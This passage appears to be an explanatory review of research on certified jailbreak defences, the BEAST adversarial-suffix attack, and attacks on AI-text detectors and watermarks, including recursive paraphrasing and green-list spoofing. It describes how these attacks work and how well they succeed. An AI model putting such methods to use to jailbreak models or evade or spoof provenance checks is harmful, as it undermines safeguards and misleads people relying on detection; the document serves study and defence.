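Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that used methods such as role-play and invented scenarios. Across six open models, the average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

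The comparison with no defence is noisy. The attack success rate for one model rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. A filter that only blocks prompts can't raise that rate, so the rise must come from random variation or some other difference between the runs. The lack of any effect from erasing more text is better evidence. It fits the theory and does not contradict the certificate, which never covered rewording.

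The certificate also covers only the filter's label. The model may refuse a harmful request that the filter misses, or give harmful advice in response to a question that the filter correctly passes. Estimating how often the whole system produces harmful text requires a separate test of the model's replies.

### Later certificates for text

Several later methods cover attacks that change existing words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifications against word substitutions, using a theorem from Levine and Feizi's earlier work on hiding random pixels. It trims a text to its most informative words and makes 1,000 copies, replacing a random selection of words in each with synonyms. It then groups the copies by meaning, keeps the largest group and takes a vote.

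The theorem limits how far an attacker can shift the vote. If each copy keeps s of the text's n words and the attacker changes d of them, the share of copies that retain at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For a 20-word text with five words kept, one changed word appears in a quarter of the copies. In the basic form of the argument, a lead greater than 2Δ is safe, for the same reason as in strip voting.

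With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, Wang and colleagues' method, CluCERT, certified an average of 1.58 changed words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. The better of two earlier methods certified 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as that method, because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources instead of from a language model.

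One reason for caution is that these certificates apply to the trimmed text, but changing a word in the full text could affect which words remain after trimming. Another is that the method counts votes only among the copies it keeps, while the theorem concerns all of them. Khilji and colleagues found that a similar substitution could produce false certificates for images. Without the grouping step, the averages were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so most of the improvement does not depend on that step.

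Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied smoothing to safety filters by replacing random tokens and averaging the filter's answers. They certified a GPT-4o filter against an average of 2.02 substituted tokens anywhere in the prompt, and a Llama-3-8B filter against an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end. Both averages are well below the 20 added tokens that erase-and-check can handle with 21 checks, but the GPT-4o certificate covers small edits to the request itself.

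*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) places a statistical upper limit on the share of attacks that a filter misses. The limit holds only if future prompts come from the same mix as the labelled examples used to calculate it, so it does not cover an attacker who studies the filter and adapts. Erase-and-check does cover such an attacker when the added text is short, although its 92% and 100% figures also assume that future harmful requests resemble those in AdvBench.

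### What BEAST achieved

Feizi's group also worked on attacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes BEAST, an automated search for text to append to a prompt. BEAST's main contribution was speed. The proof behind erase-and-check covers BEAST as long as the added text is no longer than d.

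Sadasivan and colleagues tested seven open models on 100 AdvBench requests, giving each attack one minute per request on a single GPU. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the best result among the rival methods they ran.

| Model | No attack | BEAST | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 46 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 68 |
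| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia almost never refused even without the attack, so we can learn little about BEAST from their scores. The gap between Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2-7B is more informative. The two models are about the same size, but LLaMA-2 had more careful safety training, and a second minute of attack time raised BEAST's success against it only to 12%.

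When the search used ten requests at a time, the added text it found also worked on 84% of 80 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 68% with Vicuna-13B.

BEAST can also make a model answer ordinary questions badly. In a study with human judges, text added by BEAST increased Vicuna-7B's wrong answers from 37% to 52% and LLaMA-2-7B's from 41% to 53%. The "15% more incorrect outputs" in the paper's abstract therefore means 15 percentage points. LLaMA-2's resistance to jailbreaks gave it little protection against these errors. The judges also found 22% of Vicuna's replies irrelevant, but only 2% of LLaMA-2's. The study compared altered questions with unaltered ones, so some of the effect might come from adding any text to the end of a question.

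A third use of BEAST is to help detect whether a passage was in a model's training data, but the gains were small. BEAST raised the average score of one existing detection method from 58.6 to 59.9 and that of another from 56.4 to 59.1, on a scale where random guessing scores 50.

### How strong the evidence for BEAST is

The jailbreak scores depend on a lenient test. Sadasivan and colleagues generated five replies to each attacked prompt and counted a success if at least one contained no stock refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". If each reply had an independent 10% chance of containing none, the success rate under this rule would be 41%. A reply can also contain no refusal phrase and still give no harmful help. When Chao and colleagues compared a phrase-matching test with the majority view of three experts, the two agreed on only 56% of 300 examples, and the test counted 64% of the harmless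 ones as jailbreaks.

The result for Vicuna-7B is better supported. The same test gave only 7% without an attack, so lenient scoring alone cannot explain the rise to 89%. Human judges also examined 50 attacked prompts and replies from a slightly longer version of the attack, and judged 96% to be real jailbreaks, compared with 98% under the phrase test. The human review did not cover the other six models.

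The comparison with rival methods is weaker. Two of the three rivals rely on paid access to GPT-4, and Sadasivan and colleagues wrote that an equitable comparison was "not quite feasible". The third normally takes over an hour per prompt on Vicuna-7B, so a one-minute limit favours a method designed for speed. The table shows that BEAST performed best within that limit, but not that it would do so with more time.

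*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared five attacks, and BEAST was not among the three with the highest success rates. A filter that blocked prompts containing improbable word sequences reduced the success of all five to zero until the researchers adapted some of them to it. In the original BEAST experiments, a looser filter of this kind had lowered BEAST's success rate on Vicuna-7B only from 89% to 70%.

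Other researchers have since used BEAST to test defences. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), training Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on BEAST attacks reduced BEAST's success rate from nearly 100% to around 20%. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses it as one of six attacks to evaluate newly trained models.

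Newer open models vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks without any added defence, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Attacks that spread a request over four messages succeeded much more often, even with a monitor checking the conversation. Their success rates ranged from 5% for OLMo-3.1 to 76% for DeepSeek-r1, which had refused every single-message attack. Unlike BEAST's prompts, these were not tailored to each model, and the tests did not include the leading closed models.

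## Why AI-text detectors and watermarks can fail

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, attacked four kinds of software for recognising AI text and proved a limit on how well any such software can perform. The four kinds of detector work as follows:

- A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples of human and AI text.
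- A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples and relies on statistics instead. DetectGPT, for instance, makes small changes to a passage and checks how far they lower the probability that a language model gives it. The drop tends to be larger for AI text.
- A watermark detector looks for a hidden statistical pattern that the AI's developer put into its output.
- A retrieval detector searches a database of everything the AI has written for a passage with a similar meaning.

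The watermark in most of these experiments came from John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, also at Maryland. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule uses the previous token to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the model favours green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, about a quarter of the tokens in a person's text will be green by chance. Watermarked text contains many more, so anyone who has the rule can check for the watermark by counting green tokens.

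### Paraphrasing

In a paraphrasing attack, a second, often smaller model rewords the AI's text. Sadasivan and colleagues also fed the reworded text back into the paraphrasing model for up to five rounds, which they called recursive paraphrasing. Most of their tests used passages of about 300 tokens that the open models OPT and GPT-2 wrote as continuations of news articles.

Two measures appear in the results. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of AI texts that a detector catches when it is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

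| Detector and AI model | Measure | No attack | One paraphrase | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, OPT-13B | TPR at 1% FPR | 99.8% | 80.7% | below 20% (five rounds) |
| DetectGPT, GPT-2 | AUROC | 0.965 | 0.598 | about 0.20 (best of ten) |
| OpenAI's larger trained classifier, GPT-2 | TPR at 1% FPR | 100% | about 92% | about 80% (best of ten) |
| Retrieval, OPT-1.3B | detection accuracy | near 100% | near 100% | below 60% (five rounds) |

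In the "best of ten" attacks, the attacker makes ten paraphrases, scores each with the detector and keeps the one it rates most human. This requires access to the detector, which a student may not have. The method probably also explains a much lower DetectGPT AUROC of 0.252, which the paper's introduction reports without stating the conditions. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rates the reworded AI text as more human than real human text.

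The introduction also gives no conditions for its watermark figures, a fall in detection from 99.3% to 9.7%. They are consistent with a version of the attack that keeps the least detectable output from the five rounds of paraphrasing, which brought detection below 10% in every setting tested. Passages of 50 or 100 tokens were even easier to disguise, and after recursive paraphrasing the watermark detector did no better than chance on them.

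A high AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is. In Sadasivan and colleagues' fuller results for GPT-2, the best version of DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.976 before any attack but caught only 59.9% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Paraphrasing the texts once cut that to 8.4%. The trained classifier held up much better on news, but on web articles about subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity, it caught 0.6% of GPT-2's texts before any attack.

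A later test used a newer watermark and a stronger model, Llama-2-13B. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one paraphrase and to 26.4% after five.

Paraphrasing text to evade a detector is useful only if the text keeps its meaning. Online workers graded paraphrases of 20 watermarked passages from 1 to 5, with three workers for each paraphrase. Over all five rounds of paraphrasing, 70.4% of the grades for DIPPER, the main paraphrasing model, were 4 or 5 for preserving the meaning. The 77% in the paper's introduction matches only the second round. By the fifth round the share had fallen to 61.4%, and workers gave another 17.5% of the grades to paraphrases they judged to have kept the original's topic but lost most of its information. The overall share for Llama 2's paraphrases was higher, at 83%. The figures vary from round to round because there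 were so few passages, but the DIPPER texts that were hardest to detect had often lost some of their meaning. That may not matter to someone posting spam, but a student would probably have to correct the text by hand.

### False accusations and spoofing

A detector can also flag text that a person wrote. In April 2023 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested a new detector for teachers and reported that it had flagged an innocent student. In spoofing, an attacker causes this error on purpose. The attacker could make an offensive text look like the product of a particular company's AI, or get another writer accused of cheating.

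Sadasivan and colleagues spoofed the green-list watermark by collecting a large amount of the model's output and estimating which common words the watermark made more likely after which others. A person could then use those words to write text that the detector would label as AI-generated. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it nearly always scored the spoofed human text as more likely to be AI than real AI text. Only 42.6% of the tokens in the paper's readable example were green, just enough to pass the detector's threshold, compared with about 58% in genuine watermarked text, so some of the other spoofed text must have been less natural.

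Retrieval can fail in a different way if someone asks the AI to reword another person's essay, because the reworded copy enters the database and the original then looks like AI output. Trained classifiers were harder to spoof. The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of AI texts and added a suspicious-looking human passage to the start of other human texts. DetectGPT's false alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, while OpenAI's two classifiers gave almost no false alarms.

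### A limit on every detector

The paper's theorem uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag. The chance that an AI text falls in that set can exceed the chance for a human text by at most TV, so

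TPR ≤ FPR + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. The TPR can never be above FPR + TV or above 1, and adding up the area under that ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 or catch more than 21% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. If TV is 0.5, the limits are 0.875 and 51%. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which explains the mathematics for general readers, shows that with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the best possible detector has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, which is 40% for a TV of 0.2 and 25% for 0.5.

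The same argument applies to paraphrasing. If a machine and a group of people each reword the same passage, and the total variation distance between their versions is small, any watermark detector must either miss many of the machine's versions or flag many of the people's.

All of this is proved, but the theorem does not give the TV for any real model. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people, but the evidence for that is thin. They trained small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, on artificial data and found that larger networks came closer to the data. They also estimated TV after projecting texts into a simpler form, and found that it fell with model size. Projection can hide differences between two sources but cannot add any, so the TV between the full texts could still be large.

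Model size is also a poor predictor of how human a current chatbot sounds. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to write in a certain style, which can make their text easier to recognise even as the underlying model improves.

### Replies from Maryland colleagues

Six other researchers in Feizi's department were the first to reply, within weeks. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a detector may have more than one text to examine. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the TV for a single post is above zero, however small, the TV between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 as independent samples accumulate.

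Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and a guess based on one post is right 55% of the time. A guess based on whether the phrase appears in more than half of an account's posts is right about 84% of the time with 100 posts and 98% with 400. In general, the number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², so half the distance requires four times as many samples.

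Sadasivan and colleagues replied that samples are often neither independent nor plentiful. Sentences in the same document are related, a person may edit some of a bot's posts, and a teacher can't ask a student to write an assignment many times. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also says that Chakraborty's result gives no useful guarantee for a single essay when TV is small. Both theorems are correct, but Chakraborty's suits bot accounts, while Sadasivan's is closer to the case of a teacher judging one essay.

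The second reply is that watermarks increase the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text by design. Someone with the secret rule can detect a pattern that human text almost never contains, even if the wording looks ordinary to everyone else. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) tested how well this pattern survives rewriting. After one paraphrase by GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, AUROC stayed above 0.85 with about 200 tokens of text and above 0.9 with 600. They also paid 14 graduate students to reword watermarked passages, with prizes for those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. The students removed it more effectively than the paraphrasing models did, but the detector could still recognise their text after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

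These results are compatible with the collapse that Sadasivan's team saw at 300 tokens. The detector measures how far the number of green tokens exceeds what chance would give. For a text of T tokens, with a share γ of the vocabulary on each green list, its score is

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector needs about 300 tokens if paraphrasing leaves 35% of them green, and about 1,200 if it leaves 30%, which is half the excess over chance. Each round of rewording therefore makes a short passage much harder to detect, though a long report may still be detectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test repeated paraphrasing in these experiments, so their results do not show how long a text would have to be for detection after five rounds.

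They also proposed a partial defense against spoofing. The version of the watermark that Sadasivan's team spoofed chose its green list based on one preceding token, so an outsider could work out the list by observing which words tend to follow others. Basing the list on several preceding tokens makes the rule much harder to learn.

The original paper's wording softened over the same period. The 2023 abstract claimed an "impossibility result" and called detectors "not reliable in practical scenarios", although the introduction already said that detection need not become as bad as guessing. The journal version (2025) has "stress testing" in its title, reports "varying sensitivities" to attack and describes the theorem as a framework that offers insight into the difficulty of detection. One of the main results also became weaker. In the early introduction, OpenAI's larger classifier fell to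 60% after paraphrasing, but in the later experiments it was at about 92% after one paraphrase.

### Detectors since 2023

Later in 2023, Mehrdad Saberi and colleagues in Feizi's group studied image watermarks. They added noise to a watermarked picture and had an image-generating model remove the noise, which also removed faint watermarks with little visible change to the picture. Watermarks that altered the picture more survived this process, so the researchers trained a substitute detector and made adversarial examples against it, which also fooled the real detector.

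In 2025, Shoumik Saha and Feizi had language models polish human writing to different degrees and found that detectors often flagged text with only minimal changes. The same year, Yize Cheng and colleagues used a detector's scores to guide a language model as it paraphrased text, and the results also evaded other detectors.

Commercial detectors have also improved. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared three of them with an open classifier. The best, Pangram, had false-alarm and miss rates close to zero, and it remained accurate on text altered by a tool designed to make AI writing look human. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that better models would soon make detection hopeless. Detection probably still works partly because chatbots have recognisable habits. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions two of them, correcting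 one description with another and using the word "quietly" heavily. A developer could train such habits away, and a user can ask for a different style, so low error rates may not last. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a recurring public competition that tests detectors on deliberately altered text, which is one way to keep the evidence current.

### Watermarks in everyday use

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. By then, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). The code accepts watermarking as one way to comply. Google had been watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would also watermark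 their text.

Both companies use SynthID-Text. A model normally uses a random number to choose between equally acceptable next words. SynthID-Text instead uses a secret key and the preceding words to make that choice. In the version that Nemecek's team tested, any single response is as likely as it would be without the watermark, so there is no green-list bias to affect quality.

The tradeoff is a weaker signal. Nemecek and colleagues could not test the companies' own systems, so they ran the public version on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At 1% FPR, with no attempt to remove the watermark, they detected 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, which leaves the model little choice of words, AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.57. Google also supplies a trained detector, which might do better than the simple average the researchers used, and the companies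 may apply the watermark more strongly than the public default.

Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits. Its watermark works poorly on short texts, is sparser in code, and disappears if someone rewrites every word. A positive result also doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who use Claude only to tidy their own drafts could end up with an AI mark on the text. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a trace. Translation leaves more of one because Claude chooses every word.

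Researchers still cite Sadasivan's paper in this debate. The early survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presented the paper's theorem alongside Chakraborty's reply, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) cites the paper when discussing watermarks for AI oversight. Nemecek's team uses it as evidence that paraphrasing can remove a watermark, but does not credit it with shaping the EU rules. In 2024, OpenAI gave similar reasons for not releasing a text watermark it had built, including that the watermark was easy to remove and that even a low false-alarm rate would affect many people at scale.

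That last concern depends on error rates, and Nemecek and colleagues found none disclosed for any watermark in public use. Anthropic would set the threshold for its planned detection service and settle disputes about the results itself. The researchers want independent audits and a way to contest results that does not depend on the company alone. *ByteMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark that works across different models, recommends treating a positive result as evidence rather than proof.
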